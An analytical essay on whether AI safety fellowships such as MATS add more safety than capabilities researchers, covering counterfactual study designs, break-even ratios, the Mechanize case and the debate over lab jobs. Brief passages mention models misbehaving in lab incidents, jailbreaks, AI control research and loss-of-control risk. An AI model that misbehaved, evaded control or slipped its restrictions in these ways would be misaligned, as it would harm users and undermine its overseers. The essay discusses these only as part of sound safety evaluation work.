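None of the 17 programs had published a comparison with people who did not take part, or decided before a cohort began which outcomes it would count as success. Only one had published its full cost per outcome, and two had put caveats alongside their main figure. Yet all of them score applicants numerically, turn most of them down and keep their contact details, so each could use rejected applicants as a comparison group. By the auditor's count, at least $70 million has gone into such programs.

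The auditor also found that programs that mention the counterfactual rely on participants' own accounts of it. BlueDot is a partial exception because it compared people's later jobs with the plans in their applications, but it had no information about similar people who had not taken the course. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run it, wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because the topic already interests them, "so you'll never know the counterfactual".

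Kidd replied in the audit's comments that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the deciding factor in every job. It therefore picks the strongest applicants, who presumably come because they have no better offer at the time. He pointed to the 2024 survey, in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months. He also said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had never published them.

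A program can add to safety work even if it only gets people started sooner. If 20 people start a year early, the program has added 20 years of work, as much as four people who would never otherwise have joined and who stay for five years each. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, within a few years, which would make a year's head start more valuable. But a mentor's reference may also help someone who was always going to join a capabilities team get there sooner.

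The unpublished investigations might answer some of the auditor's questions. They can't reassure anyone who hasn't read them, though, and a funder choosing among grants may not need to know what rejected applicants went on to do. Coefficient Giving has itself noticed a wide range in how applicants to one of its career-funding rounds monitor their outcomes. Clay, who compiled the LinkedIn dataset, has also asked for collaborators to study the counterfactual in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*

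One program, ML4Good, responded quickly. The bootcamp organizer, which was not among the 17, published an impact assessment it had previously used only for a funding application. It said it would aim to follow up with rejected applicants for its next cohort.

### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

The auditor proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, a method known as a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all accepted applicants with all rejected ones would overstate a program's effect, because admissions favor applicants who seem most likely to succeed. Accepted and rejected applicants near the cutoff should be much more alike.

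To answer the question about capabilities, a study would need to check the jobs of both the accepted and rejected groups several times over perhaps five years. Someone who didn't know who had been accepted would sort the jobs into safety, capabilities, product and other work, using definitions published in advance. If 10% of the accepted group were in capabilities work, the program would appear to be diverting people from it if the figure for the rejected group were 25%, but moving people into it if that figure were 5%. The application scores already exist and most jobs are public, so a first version could use past applicants if the programs handled consent and privacy properly.

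Selection is noisy enough for this to be reasonable. In an unsigned analysis of its admissions, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them.

Choosing the right cutoff is harder. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. In the track for experimental research, roughly the top 600 by score advanced to a final stage, where mentors ranked them. That cutoff is clear but would be nearly useless for the study, because mentors almost never chose people who had only just passed it. The better comparison is between the 120 or so people who received offers and the 63 on the waiting list. Researchers would have to count everyone in their original group, even if someone on the waiting list later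 got a place.

Suppose there are 120 people in one group and 63 in the other. If 10% of the first group and 25% of the second worked on capabilities, the gap would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12, so one round could detect a program that diverts many people from capabilities work. If the shares were 10% and 5%, the gap would be 5 points with a margin of about 8, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take around 430 people in each group, so MATS would have to combine several years of applicants or pool its data with other programs.

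Some rejected applicants also get training later or elsewhere. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, or 26%, had applied before. Others go to ERA, LASR or ARENA instead. If half the waiting list finds a place in a similar program, the study will mostly compare MATS with its alternatives. It could find that MATS makes no difference even if the programs together make a large one. That result would still help a funder decide whether MATS should grow, but it wouldn't settle whether training programs benefit the field as a whole.

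Choosing participants by lottery would make admitted and rejected applicants more comparable than any scoring system can. Athey and Palikot (2022) did this for two oversubscribed programs that helped women in Poland move into technology jobs. They estimated that 29% of applicants to the mentoring program would have found such a job within four months without it, so the program's placement rate alone would overstate its effect.

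Kidd doubted that a lottery would be worth the downsides for MATS. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors might leave if MATS assigned them weaker fellows. He also considers 6 to 18 months a long time to wait for the most important results, such as new organizations and leading research jobs. These are good reasons not to randomize a whole cohort, but weaker reasons not to hold a lottery among applicants whom a mentor considers about equally good. As the auditor pointed out, they don't apply at all to looking up past applicants.

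A study of applicants near the admission cutoff would miss the strongest ones. An organizer at ML4Good said that its bootcamps exist mainly for the best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Another commenter raised a similar point, and the auditor answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a program, so its effect may be largest near the cutoff. This is a reasonable guess for ordinary jobs, but Hobbhahn was an obvious candidate for a safety career and still credits MATS with the existence of his company. An equally strong fellow could found a capabilities company, and a study of borderline applicants would miss that too.

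## How many capabilities researchers would cancel out one safety researcher?

When a program adds people to both safety and capabilities work, its overall effect depends on how many it adds to each and how much each of them matters:

net impact = (added safety researchers × benefit of each) − (added capabilities researchers × harm of each)

"Added" means compared with what would have happened without the program, so someone who, because of the program, works at a safety nonprofit instead of on a pretraining team counts as both one more safety researcher and one fewer capabilities researcher.

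Call the numbers of added researchers *S* and *C*, the benefit of each safety researcher *b*, and the harm of each capabilities researcher *h*. The program does good overall if *S* × *b* is larger than *C* × *h*, which is the same as

*b* / *h* > *C* / *S*

The left side is the break-even ratio, the number of added capabilities researchers whose harm would cancel the benefit of one added safety researcher. The invented cohort of 100 added 20 people to safety and 5 to capabilities, so *C* / *S* is one quarter. That program does net harm only if one capabilities researcher does more than four times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. If the two effects are equal in size, the harm cancels a quarter of the benefit.

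Whether this margin is comfortable depends on how many people a program adds to each field. A program that added nobody to safety would be harmful if it added even one person to capabilities, whatever the break-even ratio. Years of work are also a better unit than people, because a program can lead someone to start sooner in either field.

### The published guesses

In 2023 Kidd guessed that one additional median MATS scholar working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. His reasons were that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. He thought MATS was very unlikely to produce one to five median capabilities researchers per cohort, but that it would still do far more good than harm if it did.

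MATS later reported a ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job. At that ratio, a cohort of 63, the size of the winter 2023–24 program, would send about six people into capabilities work. Some of them would have gone there anyway, so MATS could easily have added between one and five.

*AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (community building), a 2023 post by someone who had helped run AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard, put the break-even ratio of capabilities to safety researchers at "maybe >10:1, not sure". The reasoning was that excitement about AI had grown so much that a few more capabilities researchers would make little difference. A comment under the post suggested about 20:1, on the principle that a program shouldn't worsen the existing ratio.

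The highest guess is from the March 2026 comment that gave the 8:1 figure. The commenter, apparently Kidd again, put the break-even ratio closer to 100, but said 10 "isn't crazy". The commenter gave no reason for the higher figure, which is at least ten times the one from 2023.

The table shows how much of a program's benefit the harm would cancel under each guess. The 8:1 column assumes that none of the alumni working in safety or capabilities would have entered their field without the program. The last column is a stress test. It takes 100 alumni, with 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities, and assumes that only 13 of the 80 in safety, but all 10 in capabilities, entered their field because of the program. Thirteen is about one in six of the 80, the share that BlueDot Impact found for its course, and is probably too low for MATS.

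| Guess | Break-even ratio | Benefit canceled at 8:1 | Benefit canceled if 13 added to safety and 10 to capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd, 2023 | 5 to 10 | 1.3% to 2.5% | 8% to 15% |
| *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* | Over 10 | Under 1.3% | Under 8% |
| Comment under that post | 20 | 0.6% | 4% |
| Comment of March 2026 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Under all of these guesses, including the stress test, MATS does much more good than harm, but none of them is based on measurement. Measuring *h* requires knowing how much later a lab would have finished a model without a particular researcher, and how much more dangerous the earlier date was. Measuring *b* requires knowing how much one person's safety research reduced the chance of a disaster that may never happen.

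Kidd's first reason is also about the median capabilities researcher, and a MATS fellow who leaves safety is unlikely to become one. The median researcher may well work on something harmless, but two of the three people who ticked the capabilities box in the 2024 survey were doing pretraining at Anthropic.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone on a frontier pretraining team does 20 times the harm of a median capabilities researcher. Kidd's break-even ratio of 5 to 10 then falls to 0.25 to 0.5. At 8:1, the harm would cancel between a quarter and half of the benefit. In the stress test, the harm would be one and a half to three times the benefit, so the program would be net harmful. But if the break-even ratio for a median researcher is 100, the harm would cancel only 15% of the benefit even in the stress test.

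MATS therefore looks harmful only if several pessimistic assumptions hold at once, but none of them is absurd, and the 8:1 ratio can't rule them out.

People have also been too optimistic about the jobs alumni take. In the comments on the 2023 post, one person estimated that university safety groups produced around 20 median safety researchers' worth of work for every median capabilities researcher's worth, with a range of 10 to 50, but didn't "really trust" these numbers. Another was surprised by them, and knew people who had gone through such programs and then went to work on capabilities because they couldn't find safety jobs or didn't want them. A third had heard MATS participants joke that they would have to work on capabilities too. The 8:1 figure for MATS is below that range, although MATS is a different kind of program.

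### Does a better ratio mean less risk?

The reader who defended MATS in the March 2026 thread argued that one more person should add more to safety than to capabilities, because safety is more neglected. The reader gave a made-up example with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If MATS sent 500 people into each field, there would be 10,500 and 1,500, a ratio of 7:1. The reader thought this ratio was much better, and that it was very pessimistic to assume half of MATS fellows would go into capabilities.

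The figure for safety is realistic. *Field Building Analysis* gives 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them technical. Counting only the technical staff, the starting ratio would be about 17:1, though the figure of 10,000 capabilities researchers has no source.

By this reasoning, a program improves matters if it adds fewer than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. The break-even ratio is the ratio of the two fields' sizes, which may be why several of the guesses are near 10 or 20. A program could therefore add 4,999 people to capabilities and 500 to safety and still count as an improvement.

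In a simple model, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers determines the outcome. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after a fixed amount of capabilities work, say 100,000 researcher-years, and safety depends only on the amount of safety research done by then. With 10,000 capabilities researchers, dangerous systems arrive in 10 years, by which time 1,000 safety researchers will have done 10,000 researcher-years of work. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

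| | Capabilities researchers | Safety researchers | Ratio | Years until dangerous AI | Safety researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10:1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| The reader's example | 10,500 | 1,500 | 7:1 | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| MATS, if 80% of 446 fellows join safety and 10% join capabilities | 10,045 | 1,357 | 7.4:1 | 9.96 | 13,500 |
| Half as many again in both fields | 15,000 | 1,500 | 10:1 | 6.7 | 10,000 |

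In the reader's example, the world gets 43% more safety research but loses almost six months. With the MATS split, it gets 35% more and loses 16 days. That is a far better tradeoff, though the calculation assumes that none of the fellows would have entered either field without MATS.

The last row tests the argument by keeping the ratio at 10:1 and the amount of safety research unchanged, while dangerous AI arrives more than three years sooner. Someone who looks only at the ratio would have to be indifferent to the earlier arrival.

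Few people who worry about AI would be indifferent to how soon it arrives. Laws, treaties and new institutions take years to set up, however many researchers there are. Some research is also hard to speed up by adding people, because one result has to come before the next. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd himself said that AI might be more dangerous the sooner it arrives, since there would be less time for technical research and policy. He hoped for a slow international phase-in lasting perhaps ten years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

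The model also assumes that safety researchers don't speed up AI development. If each of them contributes half as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does, the reader's 1,000 newcomers bring the dangerous date forward by over seven months instead of just under six. Under the same assumption, even a program that sent 500 people into safety and nobody into capabilities would bring it forward by nearly three months.

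Whether the assumption of a half is too high or too low depends on the research. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* lists among its author's hesitations the possibility that writing and recruitment about alignment have already done more for capabilities than for alignment. If that is true of some kind of safety work, and the speed matters enough, then *b* is negative for that work, and placing more people in it would add to the harm instead of offsetting it.

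So the reader's example works as a reply to people who care only about the balance between the fields. For someone who thinks the main problem is that AI is arriving too fast, the example involves a large gain in safety research and a smaller loss of time, with no way to weigh one against the other.

### What headcounts miss when AI does the research

All these calculations count people, but AI agents now do a growing share of research at the labs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

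This doesn't mean that each employee now counts as several. OpenAI had reported earlier that its research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered. Three agents that spend all day on failed experiments count the same as three that find a better way to train a model.

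Agents could make an added capabilities researcher matter more or less, depending on what labs are short of. *h* rises if labs lack people who can choose good experiments and notice when an agent has gone wrong, because each new hire puts many agents to better use. It falls if labs lack computing power, because a new hire mostly competes with colleagues for the same chips. The uneven results suggest that the effect also depends on the hire's skills. Someone who can write the code that agents get wrong would be harder to replace than someone who watches training runs.

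The benefit of a safety researcher changes too, though not necessarily by the same amount. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, the $12,000 of computing time that MATS offered each fellow for summer 2026 would last five days. It would last about half a day for OpenAI's heaviest users, who reach $23,000 a day according to Udinmwen. Many safety projects don't need much computing power, but for those that do, counting researchers equally now overstates how much one at a nonprofit gets done relative to one at a lab. This would lower the break-even ratio for alumni who work outside the labs.

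One reader of Bergal's post went further and guessed that about half of those who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. For those people, *b* could be close to zero if research is all they do. Another reader thought this missed the point, arguing that very little of the field's impact comes from research and most comes from helping people understand the situation and what might reduce the danger. The first reader agreed that their own argument applied much less to policy and communications.

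The reply is reasonable for a policy fellowship, but most MATS fellows train to do technical research. A 2023 guess about their value therefore needs revising, even if it was right at the time. The guesses about capabilities researchers need revising for the same reason.

### The exceptional few

A program's total harm depends on the average effect of the capabilities researchers it produces, and the median can be much lower than the average if a few people have very large effects. Suppose 99 out of 100 capabilities researchers each bring dangerous AI forward by an hour, and the other brings it forward by a year. The median effect is an hour, but the average is almost four days.

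A few hundred alumni are too few to estimate such an average. Even if none of the 446 people who had been through MATS by the end of 2025 had founded a major capabilities company, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 150, or three founders among the next 450 fellows. Comparing two medians also leaves out exceptional people in safety. By May 2023, Kidd could name three organizations or teams that MATS alumni had started: Apollo Research, Leap Labs and a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations.

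The history of the labs is the main reason to take the harmful exceptions seriously. By 2017, when only a few dozen people worked on AI safety full-time, people worried about AI had already helped found both DeepMind and OpenAI. If such a small group was responsible for that, its effect was extraordinary.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Labenz recalled that even people very worried about AI had accepted an argument for founding Anthropic at the time: safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, so a safety-minded company should build them. A training program could produce another founder who finds this argument convincing. Kidd replied that a lot of good research on the inner workings of models uses openly available ones somewhat behind the best, but that research on supervising more capable systems probably needs newer models.

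Bergal rejected the argument that the founding of the labs makes capacity-building's record so far negative. She didn't think the labs had sped up AI so much that a world without them would have much more time to prepare usefully. She thought that world would face the same risks "more blindly". She also expected any future speed-up from capacity-building to be much smaller than in the past.

Habryka was less sure, thinking it "pretty plausible" but not obvious that capacity-building had been strongly harmful so far. He argued that anyone who blames it for the labs has to count its benefits just as broadly. People in the movement have a public record of worrying about AI for a long time, for altruistic reasons, and of trying to solve the problem. The movement is one of the few places others can turn to when deciding what to do about AI. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm from the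 labs speeding up AI. His main complaint was that some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, depending largely on the incentives it exposes people to.

Habryka is right that the accounting has to be consistent, but that doesn't settle whether the total is positive. He and Bergal disagree mostly about what people would have done with extra time. In the interview, Kidd supported her side, at least on RLHF. He said that if ChatGPT had come out a year or two later, the additional safety research would have been fairly insignificant because the field was so small. He thought ChatGPT had helped the field grow, and that the first MATS cohorts, which came before it, had less direction than later ones. He was still "50-50" on whether RLHF had sped up capabilities unnecessarily.

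*Field Building Analysis* estimates that the safety field has grown 21% to 30% a year since 2020. If it had grown that fast without ChatGPT, releasing the same models two years later would have made the field roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as large by the time they came out. If ChatGPT caused most of the growth, the delay would have helped much less. Nobody knows how much of the growth ChatGPT caused, so the harm the labs did by speeding up AI development remains a matter of judgment.

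Bergal's point about the future is more convincing. In 2010, few investors wanted to fund a company that aimed to build human-level AI, so a handful of worried people could greatly affect whether one existed. Today, if one founder decides against starting an AI company, many others are still trying to start one. The past still shows that concern about AI doesn't stop people from building it, and can even be why they build it.

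### The Mechanize case

A recent case is Mechanize, a company whose three founders came from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI and had received money from Open Philanthropy. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced that the company would produce the simulated workplaces, tests and training data needed for "the full automation of the economy". They noted that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and wanted to bring about the abundance they expected from automation "as soon as possible".

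The company's product is a direct input to capabilities work. The Decoder describes it as simulated offices, with email inboxes, chat and code editors, where AI agents train through reinforcement learning. Software development was the first target. An environment that rewards finishing a long coding project could help a lab build an agent that does AI research, even if the founders are more interested in ordinary office work.

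Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the announcement drew heavy criticism online. People concerned about AI safety were upset that money from their own funders had supported people who now wanted to speed AI up. Others answered that Epoch had never been a safety organization. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that he had helped start it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of those risks as he learned more. He also said that its staff held a range of views.

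The case is poor evidence that safety training turns people into capabilities researchers. The founders were employees of Epoch, which is a research institute rather than a training program. It's also unclear whether they abandoned an earlier commitment to safety, since several people who had followed their work said all three had been publicly skeptical of the usual arguments about AI risk for some time. They also think faster automation would be good, so in their own version of the formula they would count as a benefit what critics count as harm. And we can't estimate how often fellows do anything similar from three people leaving one organization.

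The founding of Mechanize shows that work meant to help people understand AI can be just as useful for speeding it up. Epoch measured what AI systems could and couldn't do, and Mechanize set out to fix the weaknesses that such measurements reveal. We don't know whether its three founders would have started the company if they hadn't worked at Epoch. They might have met elsewhere, or each taken a job at a lab.

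The size of the harm is also uncertain. According to Dataconomy (2025), Mechanize was reportedly working with Anthropic by September 2025 and offering engineers salaries of up to $500,000. But it had plenty of competition. Prime Intellect offered an open collection of environments for smaller developers, and Surge, which had reported $1.2 billion in revenue the year before, had set up a group to build them for clients. A lab that couldn't buy from Mechanize could have bought from someone else, perhaps at lower quality or a little later. Mechanize's harm is only what its environments add beyond what those alternatives would have provided.

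If all three founders had been MATS alumni, the program's ratio of safety to capabilities alumni would have fallen only from 8:1 (about 357 to 45) to about 7.4:1. Three alumni taking jobs at a company that makes image generators would have lowered it by the same amount.

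## Does joining a safety team at an AI company reduce risk?

Programs count a safety-team role at a lab as a success, as they do a job at a nonprofit or a government institute. Some critics would count it as a failure. Suppose 80 of a program's alumni work in safety, 30 of them at labs. Someone who thinks the lab jobs achieve nothing would count 50 successes, while someone who thinks each lab job does as much harm as an outside job does good would count a net gain of 20.

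Experts who are equally worried about AI disagree about whether to work with the labs. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, joined its board to help oversee safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years. He didn't think the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety work inside the companies wasn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

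Neither Christiano nor Bengio is in much the same position as a new training program graduate. Christiano has a seat on the board, and Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire people who leave AI companies.

### What a lab can offer

The practical case for joining starts with access to unreleased models, much more computing power than nonprofits have, and many skilled colleagues in one place, all of which some research needs. For example, researchers need to use an unreleased model to test whether it would help someone attack a power grid. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) similarly argues that people can write better rules for releasing a company's models if they have access to the models and to the staff who will have to follow the rules.

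A lab can also put its safety team's findings straight into its products. An outside researcher needs someone at a lab to read the paper, decide it is worth the trouble and persuade colleagues to change how they train the next model. On a safety team, getting findings adopted is part of a manager's job. This advantage matters more if very powerful AI is only a few years away, because outside ideas would have less time to spread.

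Critics reply that labs don't need safety teams to adopt a good idea, because ordinary engineers could apply a reliable method that outsiders had published. This is plausible for a simple method, but less so for one that needs months of testing on the lab's own models.

Plenty of useful research doesn't need a lab, though. AI control, the study of how to stop models from doing serious harm even if they try to, began at the nonprofit Redwood Research before labs took it up. Theoretical work needs little computing power, and an outside evaluator can call a release dangerous without contradicting an employer. New hires at a lab mostly work on someone else's research agenda, so a program graduate with an unusual idea may make more progress on it elsewhere.

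### A useful job at a harmful company

The case against lab jobs is that the company's main product is more powerful AI, so people worried about that shouldn't help build it. Joe Carlsmith accepted much of this argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), but joined Anthropic anyway after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. His new job was to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave.

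Carlsmith estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. He described the best available plan as getting lucky or having less powerful AIs solve the problem in time.

He still judged Anthropic to be good for the world on balance, though with less confidence than he would like, and he felt worse when he imagined the industry without it. A leading company can set an example in measuring danger, share credible evidence of what it finds and support regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do this.

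He also thought a job at a company could be good even if the company was not. A safety inspector can save lives at a mine that is too dangerous to operate. Critics would answer that the mine stays open because the inspector certifies it.

Carlsmith raised another objection to his particular job. Most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions won't help much. He gave this some weight, but pointed out that a model could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions. He expected to learn about both problems at Anthropic, and said that if taking the job turned out to be a mistake, he would admit it and leave.

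### Does safety work help labs move faster?

*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Remmelt Ellen, 2024) argues that tools for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn those models into products. Even research on dangerous abilities can backfire, because colleagues who hear about the findings may get ideas for new capabilities. A test of what a model can do also gives engineers a score to improve.

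Ellen also thought safety researchers could never catch up, because while they look for general ways to contain a model, other engineers at the same company are making it more complex and connecting it to more of the outside world.

80,000 Hours replied under the post, disagreeing and saying that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. It acknowledges in its guide that alignment research can speed up AI, but it guesses that a lot of this research still reduces risk on balance. It also acknowledges that experts disagree strongly about which research does.

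Whether joining a safety team reduces risk probably depends on the team. Protecting model weights from theft does little to make the next model more capable, and may keep the current one away from people who would use it recklessly. A researcher who makes a chatbot more reliable is directly improving the product, and what they learn may not apply to much stronger systems. Programs that report only how many alumni have "safety" jobs at labs count both kinds of work together.

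Successful safety work could also do harm by hiding the problem. Yair Halberstadt's *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) describes a dispute over "prosaic" alignment, which works on models built with current methods. Opponents say it lets labs deploy models sooner without solving the problem for superintelligence. They also say it makes a "warning shot" less likely, meaning a survivable accident bad enough to make the world pause AI development. Supporters answer that current methods could let people safely use AI a generation or two more advanced, which could then help with alignment research.

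The warning-shot argument works only if an accident is frightening but survivable and governments respond by stopping AI development, which would take unusual luck. The supporters' plan is a gamble too, because researchers would have to trust the AI's help on the problem they can't yet solve.

### The company's reputation

Ellen's other main complaint was that safety teams make labs look responsible, which helps them recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic before he started. He was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought the typical employee there was, and he might have pushed harder for regulation. Most new hires don't publish their disagreements, so outsiders know only that they took the job.

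A commenter under Ellen's post argued that refusing a job wouldn't help, because the company would hire someone less concerned about safety and still advertise its safety work. Ellen replied that looking only at individual decisions was too limiting, and that if the whole AI safety community stopped recommending lab jobs and openly criticized the labs, many more people would see the need to restrict what the labs do. Ellen would even prefer that less talented and "sketchy-looking" people took the jobs.

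Both could be right. One graduate who turns down Anthropic barely affects its reputation, but a large training program that stopped sending people there might affect it noticeably. Programs therefore can't justify their policy toward labs just by showing that each placement made sense on its own.

Halberstadt thought refusing was a mistake for the individual too. An equally talented replacement would do the research the employer cares about most, such as patching the current model so it can ship. Someone worried about superintelligence would be more likely to choose work that might still apply to it.

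One reader answered that if the replacement is as good, the worried person is free to do something else. The reader thought that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the advocacy group Encode probably reduced extinction risk more per person than most lab alignment teams. The reader added that both groups needed people, and that probably only someone who cared about the risk would apply. Halberstadt replied that the post was for people whose alternative was an ordinary job outside safety, and that anyone with a more useful safety job should keep it.

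After that concession, the argument supports a lab job for a program graduate whose only other offer is from a bank, but not for one who could work at METR.

Other organizations also lose talent when labs hire so many people. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that society could lose the expertise to govern AI as companies draw professors and students away from universities. Carlsmith agreed that it was a real concern that Anthropic already employed so much of the safety community's talent, but he decided he could do more there than elsewhere and accepted that he was adding to the concentration.

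### Influence from the inside

Safety staff might also change what a company decides. Colleagues pick up one another's beliefs, so an engineer who eats lunch with someone worried about catastrophe may start to take the risk seriously. Employees can also be powerful when they act together. When OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, staff support helped bring him back within days. But the staff were opposing the board that was supposed to keep the company true to its mission, and safety advocates usually hope for a different kind of influence.

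A junior researcher has much less influence over the company. To steer a lab, they would have to reach a senior position, keep their own views on the way up, and then persuade the company to act against its financial interests. Ellen points out that managers can also tell safety researchers to do other work or leave. 80,000 Hours is more favorable to lab jobs in general, but advises readers to treat influence over the company as a bonus rather than a main reason to join.

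People who are worried don't always object, either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among his former colleagues. In his account, which Bengio quotes, they had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of disaster. The reader who recommended METR similarly said that most people on alignment teams don't speak up forcefully, although some who do so have a huge impact.

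*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Safety staff probably helped find the problems and argued for the change. But the incidents were public and gave the companies other reasons to act, so it's hard to know how much difference internal pressure made.

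One company's decision can also affect others. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced the similar policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within the following year. If so, the people who wrote the first policy had an effect well beyond their employer. A researcher who joined later to run the tests it required may have done useful work, but can't take credit for influencing the other companies.

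### Warning the public

Insiders may learn of dangers first, and people may take their warnings more seriously. In the post announcing his resignation, Coxon wrote that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at about the same time, so he can't have been responsible for all of it. But someone who had turned down a job at Anthropic probably wouldn't have drawn the same reaction. Halberstadt makes this point about resignations generally, and advises new hires to say publicly, before they start, what would make them quit.

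Critics doubt that a new hire will ever be in a position to give such a warning. Labs worry about leaks and may share the most important information only with senior staff. An employee can usually give only one warning, since the company will keep a known whistleblower away from sensitive work even if it can't legally fire them. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious, so people who wait for better evidence may speak up too late.

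In 2024, Ellen and a commenter disagreed about when insiders at AI labs should come forward. The commenter expected them to do so once AI became dangerous enough, and thought there was nothing to report yet because everyone knew what the labs were trying to build. Ellen argued that insiders should start with existing harms, such as the illegal use of data, because waiting until AI could run on its own would leave almost no margin for error.

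Employment can also make people less willing to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or even acknowledging the agreement. It stopped after a public outcry. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before joining Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned his finances so that he would be comfortable even if he left or his Anthropic shares lost value. One reader thought he shouldn't take shares, because he might one day have to judge further training unsafe when stopping it could cost him a fortune.

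A well-known writer can ask for such terms. Someone applying for a first research job probably can't, or may not think to.

### A hundredth of a percentage point

Defenders of lab jobs say critics expect too much of one person. They argue that if labs have a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, a researcher who raises it to 20.01% has achieved something extraordinary. If failure would kill all 8 billion people alive, that increase would save 800,000 lives on average.

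But the researcher could also reduce someone else's chance of success. In one reply to this argument, nonprofits would have an 80% chance of solving the problem given enough time. If success by either group is enough and their chances are independent, there is a 16% chance that both fail (80% × 20%), leaving an 84% chance of a good outcome.

Raising the labs' chance by 0.01 points helps only when the nonprofits fail, which is 20% of the time. Lowering the nonprofits' chance matters only when the labs fail, which is 80% of the time. The researcher therefore does net harm by speeding up AI enough to cost the nonprofits more than a quarter of the gain:

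0.01 × 20% / 80% = 0.0025 percentage points

If the nonprofits had only a 10% chance, the loss would have to exceed about 0.011 points, more than four times as much. So someone who expects outside researchers to solve alignment, given time, should be much warier of lab jobs than someone who thinks no outside researcher is close.

The defender answered that the benefits would clearly outweigh the speedup if labs could solve alignment at all. That may be true with realistic numbers, but those numbers can't come from the calculation. Even the gain of 0.01 points is an assumption. If each of 500 safety researchers achieved it, they would raise the odds by 5 points in total, which is plausible only if their work still matters for superintelligence. One more researcher would probably add less than the average.

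### What the two sides assume

Some critics think labs are only pretending to work on alignment, since serious research would produce warnings that hurt the business. They also suspect that people believe in the labs' approach because it lets them take exciting, well-paid jobs without guilt. A defender pointed out that the same suspicion could apply to nonprofit researchers, who get interesting jobs without competing with the best engineers in the industry. Neither accusation helps much in judging whose research will work.

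The technical disagreement is more important. The defender expected successful alignment to look like ordinary AI research: training models, studying their behavior and correcting what goes wrong. A lab is the obvious place to work for someone who believes this. Critics answer that guardrails that fail to stop flattery or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) in today's models won't contain a superintelligence. Models are much more capable now than when this argument took place, but the worry about alignment remains. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

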